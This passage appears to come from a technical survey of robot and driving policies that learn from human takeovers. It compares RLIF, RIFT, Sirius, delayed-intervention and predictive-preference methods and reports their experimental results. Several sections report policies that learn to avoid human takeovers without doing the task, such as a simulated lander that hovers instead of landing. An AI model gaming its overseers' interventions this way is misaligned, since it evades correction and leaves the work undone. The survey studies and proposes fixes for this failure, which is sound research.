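A human operator then supervised a real robot arm, taking control by touching a 3D mouse. The robot had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters and, in a separate task, hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. It started with five imperfect demonstrations and received ten commands a second. After six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets and computation, it inserted the peg in all 20 test trials. It unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds.

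These conditions suited RLIF. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so with γ = 0.99, a penalty on the last step still counted at 61 percent of its full weight when discounted back to the first. The operator also intervened whenever the robot seemed to be performing suboptimally, so the robot presumably had to do the task to avoid a takeover and could not just hover safely above the hole.

RLIF did less well when four other people supervised it for Teegavarapu and colleagues' ranking of algorithms. It failed to learn within the available 8,000 or 12,000 steps. A method that learned from a reward for success and did not penalize takeovers also failed, so the short training time may have contributed to RLIF's failure as much as the penalty did.

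### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa object that many policies can avoid takeovers without doing what the supervisor wants. They demonstrate this with a simulated lunar lander, which the supervisor stopped if it descended too quickly near the ground. The lander could avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away.

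Their analysis describes a policy by its visitation distribution d(s, a), the share of its (discounted) time that it spends taking action a in state s. If φ(s, a) is the chance of a takeover for that pair, the policy's takeover rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a)·φ(s, a)

The distributions that policies can produce form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Because I(d) is a weighted sum, the policies with the fewest takeovers occupy a corner, an edge or a whole side of that solid. If the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, these policies are all at a single corner, and avoiding takeovers is the same as acting optimally. But nearly every policy has the fewest takeovers if the supervisor objects to only one action in one state.

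Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies in this least-takeover set. A smaller difference means a more informative supervisor. Suppose a car earns 1 for arriving and 0 for staying parked. A supervisor who reacts only to danger takes over in neither case, so the difference is 1, and minimizing takeovers gives no reason to prefer arriving. If the supervisor also takes over whenever the car waits for no reason, the difference falls to 0.

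This set can exclude an action even if nobody objects to it at the time. The mistake at step 60 causes no immediate takeover, so φ is 0 there, but it makes the takeover at step 75 unavoidable. If some policy can avoid takeovers entirely, every policy in the set must avoid that mistake. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that an action was acceptable here than it is in EIL, because the action must also not lead to a later takeover.

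But φ is also 0 for mistakes that people never notice, so a policy that keeps making them can belong to the least-takeover set.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure when people timed the takeovers. A simulated robot had to open a cabinet, and a trained program supplied corrections when a human operator called for them. For the first 3,000 steps, RLIF with its original reward performed about as well as a version with an added reward for success and a penalty for safety violations, but then it rapidly got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the policy learning mainly to avoid takeovers. They tested only one task and limited the operator to five takeovers per 50-step episode, so an operator watching a robot do nothing could use up the takeovers before the episode ended.

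The obvious fix is to add a reward for success where one is available. *Res-HIL* (2026) combines such a reward with penalties on several steps before a takeover, and limits how many takeovers count per episode so that the penalties cannot outweigh success.

### Was tolerable behavior the goal?

The hovering lander is consistent with the guarantee for Expert Intervention Learning. Spencer and colleagues promised only that the policy would mostly stay within what the supervisor tolerates, and the supervisor tolerates hovering.

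The dispute is about whether someone who tolerates each moment is also satisfied with the whole episode. This is nearly always true for a car that only has to follow a corridor without hitting anything. It can be false for a lander, because hovering does no harm at any given second but accomplishes nothing if it goes on for an hour. Luo and colleagues' stronger guarantee avoids the problem by assuming a supervisor who objects to small losses everywhere, including the loss from wasting time.

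Real supervisors probably fall somewhere between these cases. Takeovers that follow lost progress reveal more about the task than the lander's speed limit did, but RLIF requires takeovers to depend only on the recorded state, and these don't unless that state includes recent history. Takeovers by a safety driver who cares only about collisions have the opposite problem. They may depend mainly on the present scene, but they reveal little about where the car should go.

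### RIFT: staying close to a prior policy

When several policies tie for the fewest takeovers, training needs another criterion to choose among them. RLIF's learning algorithm already has one, a small bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus keeps the policy exploring, but in the lander example it doesn't reward landing.

Pronovost and colleagues' alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀, such as a clone of some demonstrations, and penalizes departures from it. RIFT maximizes the expected value of

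Σ γᵗ·(−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω·KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)))

The KL term measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the prior's, and ω sets its weight. As ω approaches zero, the solution approaches the policy in the least-takeover set that is closest to the prior. Within that set, RIFT behaves as if each action had a reward of log π₀(a|s), plus the usual bonus for unpredictability. If the prior descends with probability 0.6 and climbs with probability 0.1, descending gets a reward of −0.5 and climbing gets −2.3. The lander therefore favors descending, provided that descending does not lead to a takeover.

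Pronovost and colleagues prove that the ideal solution has a lower takeover rate than the prior, unless the prior's rate is already as low as possible. There is no such guarantee with the bonus for unpredictability, which can raise the takeover rate if it is too large.

Pronovost and colleagues' experiments use emergency stops, which end the episode. If the learner treats a stop as the true end of the task, the policy loses all the reward it could have collected afterward. They found that this made the policy avoid stops and ruined its success rate, even when they removed the −1. RIFT therefore treats a stop as an interruption in the recording and gives the last action −1 + γ·V(s′), as if the episode had continued.

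### Results with late and mistaken stops

The simulated supervisor normally stopped the lander when an action's value was below the best action's by more than a threshold. Pronovost and colleagues then delayed the stops, added false alarms or made the supervisor miss bad actions. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

| Condition | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62 | 99 |
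| 8-step delay | 27 | 100 |
| 32-step delay | 1 | 99 |
| 64-step delay | 2 | 99 |
| False alarms in 90 percent of episodes | 67 | 91 |
| False alarms in 99 percent of episodes | 59 | 61 |
| 99 percent of bad actions missed at each step | 20 | 95 |

RIFT's tolerance of delay fits the calculation for step 60. At γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 64 steps late keeps 53 percent of its weight, and a lander that was flown badly may stay in a visibly bad position for a while. But both points also apply to RLIF, which collapsed. The prior probably explains the difference, by giving the policy an incentive to keep landing when the penalties fall in confusing places. RLIF's results at shorter delays and with false alarms vary too much between runs to show a clear trend.

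The comparison also tested RLIF under harder conditions than Luo and colleagues' experiments did. Pronovost and colleagues represented RLIF by setting ω to zero and using only emergency stops, so the policy had no corrections to learn from. In the original experiments, the corrections and skilled demonstrations in the dataset could have steered the policy toward useful behavior, much as the prior does in RIFT. This may explain why the same reward rule produced a walker that outperformed its supervisor in those experiments but a lander that didn't land in the comparison.

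In another experiment, the supervisor's speed limit was strict enough to rule out some of the expert's own landings. RIFT learned to approach the ground more slowly, and sometimes circled back to try again when its first attempt failed. Neither the expert nor the prior had done this, so a policy kept close to a prior can still learn behavior the prior lacks.

### What the prior has to know

RIFT needs a prior that contains information the takeovers lack. If π₀ chooses every action with equal probability, log π₀ is the same for all of them, and RIFT reduces to RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues also constructed a less obvious failure. They trained a prior from scratch on the takeover penalties alone and then applied RIFT with the same kind of supervision. The prior succeeded in nearly half of its episodes, but RIFT hardly changed that rate because the prior contained no information about the task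 beyond what the takeovers had already provided.

No other fixed rule for choosing a policy would work for every task either, because whenever two policies in the least-takeover set behave differently, the rule will pick the wrong one under some reward. RIFT's choice is sensible if the prior came from people doing the task, as priors usually do. Even then, there may be failures that neither the prior nor the takeovers rule out. For example, when the supervisor reacted only to the lander's horizontal movement, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground.

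None of these experiments involved human supervisors. Pronovost and colleagues chose simulation because it let them control exactly how informative the takeovers were, so they did not measure how informative real people's takeovers are. Simulation also let them train each policy for 2.5 million steps, which would take a person about 69 hours to watch at the running example's ten steps a second.

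## Blaming a stretch of behavior: reaction delay and windows

Reinforcement learning can carry RLIF's penalty from step 74 back to the mistake at step 60. Methods that copy behavior can't do this because they don't estimate values. Instead, they treat a whole stretch of driving before each takeover as suspect. How long that stretch should be depends on how long after a mistake people take over.

### How late people take over

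Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons directly measured how long people take to correct a robot in *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*. They programmed errors into a robot arm, so they knew when each error began. Eight people watched the arm insert a peg, pour foam balls from a cup, and draw and erase a square, and pushed it whenever they thought it needed correcting. The participants typically stepped in two to four seconds after the error began. They tended to react sooner to safety errors, such as a collision or a movement toward one, than to failures at the task.

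The running example runs at ten steps a second, so two to four seconds is 20 to 40 steps, and the example's 15-step delay is on the short side. But some of the measured delay is probably not reaction time. The delay was measured from when the arm left the correct path, which may have been before anyone could see the error. Participants also corrected runs that contained no error, on average about three seconds after the start, and spent about as much time correcting those runs as the faulty ones. Pang and colleagues suspect that participants had begun to anticipate errors. If people tend to push the arm about three seconds into a run whatever it does, that habit would account for part of the delay. Starting the same error at different points in the run would separate the habit from reaction time.

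*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the human operator of its robot-learning system, Sirius, took about two seconds on average to react. Only one operator supervised each task, so the estimate may not hold for other people. The number of steps in the delay also depends on how often the robot acts. Two seconds was roughly 15 steps for the Sirius robot, which acted about 7.5 times a second, and would be 20 for the car in the running example.

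### Three windows for one mistake

If the person takes over at step t, a pre-takeover window of ℓ steps covers steps t − ℓ to t − 1. Suppose again that the policy makes its mistake at step 60 and steers sensibly from step 61, and that the person takes over at step 75.

| Window length | Suspect steps | Mistake at step 60 | Sound steps before the mistake | Sound steps after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
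| 5 | 70–74 | Missed | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 60–74 | Covered | 0 | 14 |
| 30 | 45–74 | Covered | 15 | 14 |

With the 5-step window, the mistake counts as ordinary driving and all five suspect steps are innocent.

No single window length is right if the delay varies. The simulated stops in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* always came a fixed number of steps late, but human operators in the GAINS study often marked different times when they watched the same video again. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be any length from 20 to 40 steps. A 30-step window misses the mistake about half the time. A 40-step window always includes the mistake, but it also includes an average of ten steps from before it.

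More data can correct some of this wrong blame. The steps before the mistake are ordinary driving, and the car passes through similar states in many episodes without a takeover, so examples labeled good should outnumber those labeled bad. But the car reaches the states after the mistake only once it is in trouble, and a takeover usually follows, so more episodes would repeat the same wrong label on the policy's attempts to recover.

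Engineers have chosen windows of very different lengths. The garment-folding robot described earlier gives less weight to the last five seconds before a takeover, Schwager and colleagues' speed controller changes up to three seconds, and one recent driving model uses one second.

### Discarding the window

Expert Intervention Learning labels the window bad. Sirius gives it a weight of zero, so the new policy is not trained to copy or avoid what the old one did there.

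Sirius sorts frames into demonstrations, corrections, the 15 actions before each takeover, and ordinary driving by the policy. It weights each class c by P*(c)/P(c), the target share divided by the actual share, a formula that Han and colleagues later used. The target share is one half for corrections and zero for the 15 actions before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary policy driving gets the rest.

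For example, a dataset might combine 100 demonstration frames with a 200-step episode that has 20 correction frames and a 15-step window. Each correction frame gets a weight of 7.5, each demonstration frame 1, and each of the 165 ordinary policy frames about 0.3. The 15 frames in the window, which IWR would copy, get 0.

To test whether this helps, Liu and colleagues treated the window's frames as ordinary policy driving instead. With a human operator supplying the takeovers, the success rate fell on both simulated tasks (fitting a nut onto a column and hanging a tool on a hook). The test compared a 15-step window with no window, so it is evidence for leaving some frames out, but not for choosing 15 steps.

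Discarding a frame implies only that it is not worth copying, which is a weaker claim than calling it bad. If the policy steered well at step 70, Sirius loses one good example, and similar frames from elsewhere may make up for it. Expert Intervention Learning would teach the policy that steering well there was intolerable. But discarding a frame also helps less when the behavior in it really was bad. If the new policy makes the same mistake at step 60, Sirius's training objective does not penalize it, because the weighted data contain nothing about that step.

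Discarding suspect frames also makes mathematical sense for cloning methods, which minimize −w·log π(a|s) for each frame, where w is the frame's weight. If w is negative, the loss falls without limit as the action's probability approaches zero, so a few suspect frames could dominate training. Expert Intervention Learning avoids this problem because its hinge loss never falls below zero.

### Does blame work better?

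Liu and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning algorithm on the Sirius data. Its reward was −0.25 for each step in the window, 0.25 for each step of a correction and 1 for finishing the task. It did much worse than Sirius, and they attribute this to the difficulty of learning values from such data.

The rewards may have contributed to the poor result. In the running example, the 15 suspect steps add up to −3.75 and the 20 correction steps to 5, so the mistake at step 60 leads to a net gain of 1.25 before discounting. Teegavarapu and colleagues separated their two value functions to avoid this problem. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against blaming the window.

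In a second experiment, Pang and colleagues found some benefit from blaming the original motion. Their learner describes a task by how much time the robot should spend at each position or angle. It computes this description as a weighted average of demonstrations, with negative weights for examples of what not to do. One task was to carry a cup without tilting it. After one demonstration and four corrections, the error in the cup's angle was about 20 percent smaller when the learner treated the original motion as a negative example than when it used only the corrected motion.

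Negative examples also helped slightly when the robot had to wipe a whiteboard, perhaps because a negative weight on the places it had just wiped would send it to places it hadn't. That would help even if nothing was wrong with the earlier wiping.

### Writing new labels for the window

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the window to train a driving model to write better instructions. The model writes a short instruction with a reason from a camera image, then uses that text to help plan its path and speed. No human was driving in the second before the takeover, so there is no better steering to copy. But the cause of the takeover is known, and that is enough to write a better instruction. Before a likely collision, for example, the new label is an instruction to stop now to avoid it.

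The loss for each frame is

L = L_text + (1 − m)·L_driving

where m is 1 in the window and 0 elsewhere. Frames in the window therefore train the text, and affect the driving only through it.

In simulated traffic, adding these labels raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the vehicles ahead if nobody changed speed. The labels seem to have given the car a larger safety margin, but the share of routes it completed without a violation hardly changed, from 68.04 to 68.35 percent.

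The supervisor was a program with full knowledge of the simulated world. It took over when it predicted a collision within a second, when the car failed to slow down behind another vehicle, or when the car was stuck in traffic. Each takeover therefore had a definite reason, whereas engineers would have to ask a human driver for the reason or guess it. With a human delay of two to four seconds, a one-second window would also usually begin after the mistake. The labels could still help, because "stop now" may be good advice for a car already in trouble.

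### Backtracking

In *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) assume that the person would have started correcting earlier if they could react instantly. They therefore interpolate the correction back in time to supply new actions for the reaction delay.

The simplest way to do this is linear interpolation. Suppose the policy steers straight ahead at step 59 and the person steers 16 degrees left at step 75. Step 60 then gets a label of 1 degree left, step 61 gets 2 degrees, and so on up to 15 degrees at step 74.

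This is a stronger claim than calling the behavior "bad", because it specifies what the policy should have done. It is plausible for a car that drifts, since a gentle early correction can often replace a hard one later. It fails when the right action was not a milder version of the late correction. At the fork where HG-DAgger fails, the policy's wrong turn and the person's correction both go left. Any action interpolated between them is also a left turn, so backtracking would reinforce the mistake.

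Bi and colleagues also split the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts a sub-goal, a state the car should reach a little later, and the lower level picks actions to get there. This reduces the effect of the reaction delay because the sub-goal can be a state from after the person has reacted. For example, at step 65, a sub-goal 15 steps ahead is the car's state at step 80, when the person was already steering it back.

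### A tolerance that runs out

All these methods fix the suspect stretch in advance. Zhu and colleagues, whose human supervisors often took over late, try to learn which steps in it deserve the blame. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, assumes that the supervisor attaches a cost c*(s, a) to each of the policy's actions and takes over once the total for the last w steps exceeds a tolerance α:

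Σ c*(s_i, a_i) > α

A supervisor who is distracted, or who trusts the policy to recover, has a higher tolerance than an attentive one. A single critical error can still exceed that tolerance immediately.

Suppose the car drifts and each action from step 60 onward has a cost of 0.1. With a tolerance of 1.45, the person takes over at step 75, after 15 actions with a total cost of 1.5. With a tolerance of 0.45, they take over at step 65.

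The model fits a single mistake less well. If the action at step 60 has a cost of 1.5 and the sensible actions after it have no cost, the total exceeds 1.45 immediately, and the model predicts a takeover at step 61. It can produce a 15-step delay only if being in a bad place has a cost of its own. The model therefore represents a person's patience better than their slow reflexes.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' progress rule, which predicted human takeovers somewhat better than the last action did, can be rewritten as a running total of this kind. Suppose the cost of an action is the value it loses, V(s) − Q(s, a). If we ignore discounting, chance and rewards along the way, Q(s_i, a_i) is just V(s_{i+1}), and the costs over k steps add up to

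[V(s_{t−k}) − V(s_{t−k+1})] + … + [V(s_{t−1}) − V(s_t)] = V(s_{t−k}) − V(s_t)

This is the loss of progress that their rule measures, so under those simplifications the rule is a tolerance of 0.158 over nine steps.

### From ratings to rankings

The learner doesn't know the supervisor's tolerance, so Zhu and colleagues ask for it. After each takeover, the person picks one of four levels:

1. The car made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
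2. The car made a significant mistake. It would have crashed within ten steps, slowed down a lot or missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. The car was in a critical state, and only immediate action could save the drive.
4. The car had already crashed, or the person took over too late to prevent the drive from ending.

Zhu and colleagues use coarse levels because people are often inaccurate when they give exact numbers, but generally know in hindsight how late they were. But the levels describe how serious the situation had become, so someone who reacts instantly when another car swerves into their lane would still have to answer 3. This suits the method, which depends on how much cost had built up rather than how many seconds had passed.

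The ratings make it possible to compare whole segments of driving. A segment that ended in a takeover was worse than the supervisor would tolerate at the time, and a segment without a takeover was within that tolerance. A segment that ended in a takeover at level 3 must therefore have been worse than one without a takeover at level 1. But a segment that ended in a takeover at level 1 can't be ranked against one without a takeover at level 3, because the first was somewhere above 1 and the second could have been anywhere up to 3. Expert Intervention Learning, by contrast, treats the absence of a takeover the same way however tolerant the supervisor was.

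The learner trains its own cost function c(s, a) to reproduce these rankings. If C_i and C_j are the learned total costs of two segments, the predicted probability that segment i is the costlier one is

P = exp(C_i) / (exp(C_i) + exp(C_j))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss is −ln P when segment i really is the worse one. Totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the totals were reversed, the loss would be 2.13.

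The formula uses only each segment's total cost, so a single comparison pushes up the cost of every step in the takeover segment equally. The steps' costs start to differ only over many comparisons. Ordinary driving, like that of steps 45 to 59, also appears in segments without a takeover, which push its cost back down, while the mistake appears mostly in segments that end in takeovers. The sensible steps after the mistake also appear mostly in takeover segments, so they may still get more blame than they deserve.

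### Keeping the costs realistic

Rankings alone don't fully determine the costs. Adding 5 to the cost of every step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. If the learner already ranks every pair correctly, it can also keep reducing the loss by increasing the differences between the costs.

Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which uses the states where the person was driving:

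L_expert = (c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)²

Here a* is the person's action and ε is random noise. If the person steered 10 degrees and the noise changes that to 13, the learned cost should be 3. This gives the costs a zero point and a unit. The full objective for the cost function is β·L_pref + L_expert plus a penalty on large parameters, where L_pref is the ranking loss and β is its weight.

The new policy then minimizes

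c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²

again with a penalty on large parameters. The second term applies only where the person drove, and it is all that HG-DAgger uses. The first applies in every state, so it gives the policy a reason to change its action at step 60, where nobody demonstrated a better one. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how well the learned cost generalizes to actions that nobody tried there.

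### Results with human supervisors

People supervised a car in highway-env, a simple top-down traffic simulator. Zhu and colleagues do not say how many people took part. The table gives the percentage of test drives that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 34 | 24 | 40 |
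| HG-DAgger | 85 | 36 | 45 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100 | 30 | 44 |
| Direct comparisons of segment pairs | 83 | 32 | 46 |
| Noise loss without rankings | 84 | 40 | 45 |

On the highway, the car also traveled 82 percent farther than with HG-DAgger, at a slightly lower speed. In the roundabout, it completed 72 percent of drives, compared with 61 percent for both HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning. The gain at the intersection was only about one standard deviation, and the car completed about half of its drives with every method. Other simulated vehicles sometimes collided and blocked the road there, which limited what any policy could achieve.

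The highway result was also based on the most data, with over 2,200 takeovers, compared with roughly 800 for the roundabout and 1,000 for the intersection. A method that learns from the timing of takeovers should gain more from extra takeovers.

Zhu and colleagues adapted Expert Intervention Learning to late takeovers, but the car still crashed or left the road in every highway test. The method's usual labels had performed poorly with windows of 5 and 30 steps, so the researchers labeled driving good only if it came more than 30 steps before a takeover. In the running example, that rule would not label the mistake at step 60 as good. In the roundabout, the same method had fewer early endings than HG-DAgger, so it can still be useful when takeovers are late.

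Neither half of the new cost function works alone on the highway. With only the noise loss, 84 percent of drives ended early, and with only the rankings, 99 percent did. With both, the figure was 34 percent. Part of that improvement came from extra drives that nobody supervised, in which every crash automatically counted as level 4. Without those drives, the figure was 50 percent, which is a fairer comparison with HG-DAgger's 85 percent because HG-DAgger cannot use drives without corrections.

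### Do late corrections teach less?

Zhu and colleagues compared early and late takeovers directly in Humanoid, where a simulated body has to walk. The body is too hard for people to control, so a program supervised the policy instead. The program measured the squared difference between the policy's action and an expert policy's action, and took over when the total over recent steps exceeded its tolerance.

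With equal amounts of correction data, HG-DAgger reached an average reward of 4,165 when the average delay was short, 3,714 when it was medium and 3,343 when it was long. Runs ended early about a third as often with short delays as with long ones. The policy therefore learned less from late corrections.

On 150 late takeovers, Learning from Delayed Interventions scored 3,863 and HG-DAgger 3,344, with standard deviations of a little over 300. The simulated supervisor followed the same accumulated-cost rule that Learning from Delayed Interventions assumes, so its advantage might be smaller with human supervisors.

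Another simulated experiment seems to show the opposite. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) compares takeovers at six fixed times in a task where a robot opens a drawer, using the same amount of expert data for each. After training, the policy succeeded 42 percent of the time if the expert had taken over immediately, and 78 percent if the expert had waited until step 80.

The two experiments measure lateness from different starting points. In Humanoid, a late takeover comes after errors have piled up. In the drawer task, lateness is measured from the start of the episode, and an expert who takes over immediately may use much of the limited data on movements the policy could already make. A correction can therefore come too early as well as too late, and the best moment is probably close to when the policy starts to need help.

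### What the ratings cost

Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that replaced the supervisors' own ratings with a target level of tolerance, which the researchers had given the supervisor before each drive. They raised the target as the policy improved. On the highway, 58 percent of this version's drives ended early, compared with 34 percent for the version trained with the real ratings.

That is still well below HG-DAgger's 85 percent, but it doesn't show how the method would do without any ratings. The supervisors used the targets as guidance, so the targets contained information about how late each takeover was likely to be, but a robot operator or safety driver at work has no such target.

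At five seconds each, 2,200 ratings would take only about three hours, and people can give them after all the driving is over. Ratings also seem to be a better use of time than asking people which of two segments was worse. Zhu and colleagues collected about 2,200 such comparisons for the highway, and 83 percent of the resulting drives still ended early. This may be because each comparison ranks only one pair, while each rating ranks a takeover segment above every silent segment with the same or a lower tolerance.

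A paid operator could reasonably give a rating after each takeover, but few ordinary drivers would do so every time they touched the brake. Ratings also depend on what the person noticed. Someone who looks up from a phone to find the car about to crash can correctly give a rating of 3, but may not know whether the trouble began half a second or five seconds earlier.

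## Takeovers made before a mistake has happened

Windows, penalties and ratings all depend on the assumption that a mistake came before the takeover, but sometimes none did. A person who sees a parked van ahead may take the wheel because they doubt that the policy will steer around it. This anticipatory takeover is based on a forecast, and if the forecast is right, the takeover prevents the mistake, so it never appears in the log.

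### One takeover, three explanations

Suppose the policy in the running example drives well from step 0 to step 74. A van blocks its lane, and the car would reach it at step 90. The person takes over at step 75, steers around the van and hands control back at step 95.

| Case | What the policy would have done |
|---|---|
| The forecast was right | Kept going straight and hit the van |
| The forecast was wrong | Steered around the van from step 82, later than the person would have |
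| The person misread the policy's intention | Pulled in behind the van to let a passenger out |

The log could look the same in every case, and no action before step 75 was wrong. Expert Intervention Learning would still label steps 60 to 74 bad. RLIF would penalize step 74, which could teach the policy to move out earlier than it needs to. HG-DAgger would do less harm because it only copies the correction, but if the person misread the policy's intention, copying the correction would teach the car to drive past its destination. MILE's mental model of the robot can represent a forecast, but only of the robot's next action.

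Drivers sometimes take over because they expect a mistake, and then can't check whether it would have happened. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some took over before the car had begun a maneuver because they felt unsafe or didn't trust it. One driver, talking about left turns through a gap in traffic, said "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out." Another took over expecting a head-on collision, but thought afterward that the car would have corrected itself. The participants came from online Tesla communities, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how often such takeovers happen. In Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study, an experienced operator also suspected that the robot would have returned to the efficient route if the operator had waited.

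People probably take over before a mistake less often when waiting does little harm. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' pilot study of robot arms, people tended to take over after the robot had lost progress, so many of the takeovers were reactions.

Other takeovers have nothing to do with errors. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers on ordinary roads. They analyzed only 6,206, excluding those in which the driver wanted to turn or change lanes, had to stop for something like a red light, or acted for unclear reasons. A learner that treated every takeover in the full log as criticism would penalize the policy for many that only reflected the driver's own plans.

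In 2,031 of the remaining cases, the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Many drivers therefore took over while the danger was still growing. This fits drivers anticipating a problem, but it could also happen when a driver reacts late, because braking takes time.

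### What would the policy have done?

One way to check a forecast is to let the software continue in simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the self-driving company Waymo does this. Engineers start a simulation from the car's position and speed just before the takeover, feed it the recorded sensor data, and let the same version of the software drive for a few seconds. At first, other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the simulated car overlaps with one of them, a model of human reactions replaces that recording, since a real driver might have braked or swerved.

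Waymo's test cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. When Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover, 29 cases ended in contact and more than 99.9 percent did not. The operators may still have judged those other cases correctly, because only a tiny fraction of takeovers concerned safety, and a car can drive badly without touching anything. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive.

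The simulation becomes less reliable the longer it runs. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits its predictions to about a second after the car's action changes, because other drivers need roughly that long to react. The van in the example is 1.5 seconds away at the takeover, so the simulation has to run past that limit to reach it, and oncoming traffic might react in that time even though the van won't.

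Another check is to run the same scene twice, with and without supervision. *Body and Soul* (2026) did this with a robot whose supervisor was an AI model rather than a person. Under supervision, the robot failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In one case, the supervisor may have misread the scene when it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. Some of the failures may have been bad luck. The check is also of limited use on public roads, where few situations can be repeated.

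The policy's own plan is easier to record. Many robot policies plan a second or more of movement at a time, and the log could keep the plan that the takeover interrupted. In the example, that plan would take the car into the van, around it or to the curb. A single proposed action is less useful, because "straight ahead" at step 75 fits both a policy that will hit the van and one that will steer around it at step 82. Proposals made after step 75 depend on where the person has driven the car, so they no longer show where the policy would have taken it.

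### Predictive Preference Learning

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, designed their method for anticipatory takeovers. It predicts where the policy was heading and trains the policy to act differently there, without treating anything the policy did before the takeover as a mistake.

1. Every 10 steps, or once a second, the policy proposes an action. A predictor works out where the car would go if it repeated that action for 10 steps, and a screen shows the path.
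2. If the path looks dangerous, the person takes over for the next 10 steps. Otherwise the policy keeps driving.
3. At each step of a takeover, the computer stores the person's action, a_h, and asks the policy for the action it would have chosen, a_n.
4. The predictor works out the next L states the car would reach by repeating a_n. In the current state and in each predicted one, the computer records a preference for a_h over a_n.
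5. The policy trains on both the preferences and the corrections.

The training loss is

−mean[ln σ(β ln π(a_h|s̃) − β ln π(a_n|s̃))] − mean[ln π(a_h|s)]

where s̃ is a state in the preference data, s is a state where the person drove, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The second term is HG-DAgger's. The first falls as the person's action becomes more likely relative to the policy's. With β = 0.1, the value Cai and colleagues used, it is 0.85 if the policy is 20 times as likely to choose its own action as the person's, and 0.55 if the odds are reversed.

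Suppose the person steers 10 degrees left at step 75 while the policy proposes going straight. With L = 4, this one step produces five preferences for steering left, one at the car's position and four at points the car never reached, closer to the van. A 20-step correction produces 100 preferences.

The method records these preferences whichever explanation of the takeover is true. The preview could also mislead the person. The predictor repeats a single action, so the screen shows the car driving straight into a van even if the policy would have steered at step 82.

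### How long a correction stays right

The preferences assume that an action chosen now will still be the better one several steps later. This is plausible near the van. At a predicted state half a second closer, steering 10 degrees might no longer be enough, but it would still be better than going straight. The assumption fails if the obstacle is a pothole that the car would cross at step 77. By step 79 the car would have passed it, and training on the preferences would teach the policy to swerve for no reason.

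Cai and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how far the policy's expected reward, J(π_n), falls short of the person's, J(π_h):

J(π_h) − J(π_n) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

The term ε measures how much worse the policy fits the preferences than the person's own policy does. The term δ_pref measures how much the recorded pairs of actions differ from those the person and the policy would choose in the predicted states. The term δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the policy actually visits. A larger L covers more of the road ahead, which should reduce δ_dist, but it also makes the old correction less appropriate, which raises δ_pref.

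The bound explains why a moderate L might work best, but an engineer can't use it to choose the value. Longer predictions don't always reduce δ_dist, because they lead to states the policy would never visit if it would have changed its action along the way. This simple form of the bound also requires a small β. At β = 0.1, no action can be more than about 24 times as likely as another, and a policy that steers decisively would violate that condition.

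In the driving simulator, success rose as L increased from 2 to 4 and fell at larger values. Four steps last 0.4 seconds, so a steering correction seems to stay useful only briefly. The exact value was not critical, since with L between 3 and 5 the policy did better after 10,000 steps than the closest competing method did after 15,000. Cai and colleagues used L = 6 for a robot arm fitting a metal ring over a cylinder.

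### Results in simulated traffic

Five students supervised the car. In a separate experiment, a trained program replaced them and used the same predicted path to decide when to take over for every method. Proxy Value Propagation, the closest competitor, learns a value function that discourages takeovers. Each policy trained for 10,000 steps, except that Predictive Preference Learning trained for only 6,000 when the program supervised it.

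| Method | Success with human supervisors (%) | Steps driven by the human | Success with the program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 76 | 2,900 | 80 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 46 | 4,900 | 56 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 45 | 3,200 | 49 |
| IWR | 23 | 5,200 | 33 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1 | 6,900 | 11 |

The preview can't explain the whole advantage, because with the program every method used the same takeover rule. Expert Intervention Learning may have done badly because it labels the driving before a takeover as bad, and a supervisor who acts on forecasts often interrupts good driving. The method also failed on the highway when people took over late, so anticipation is probably not the only reason it did badly.

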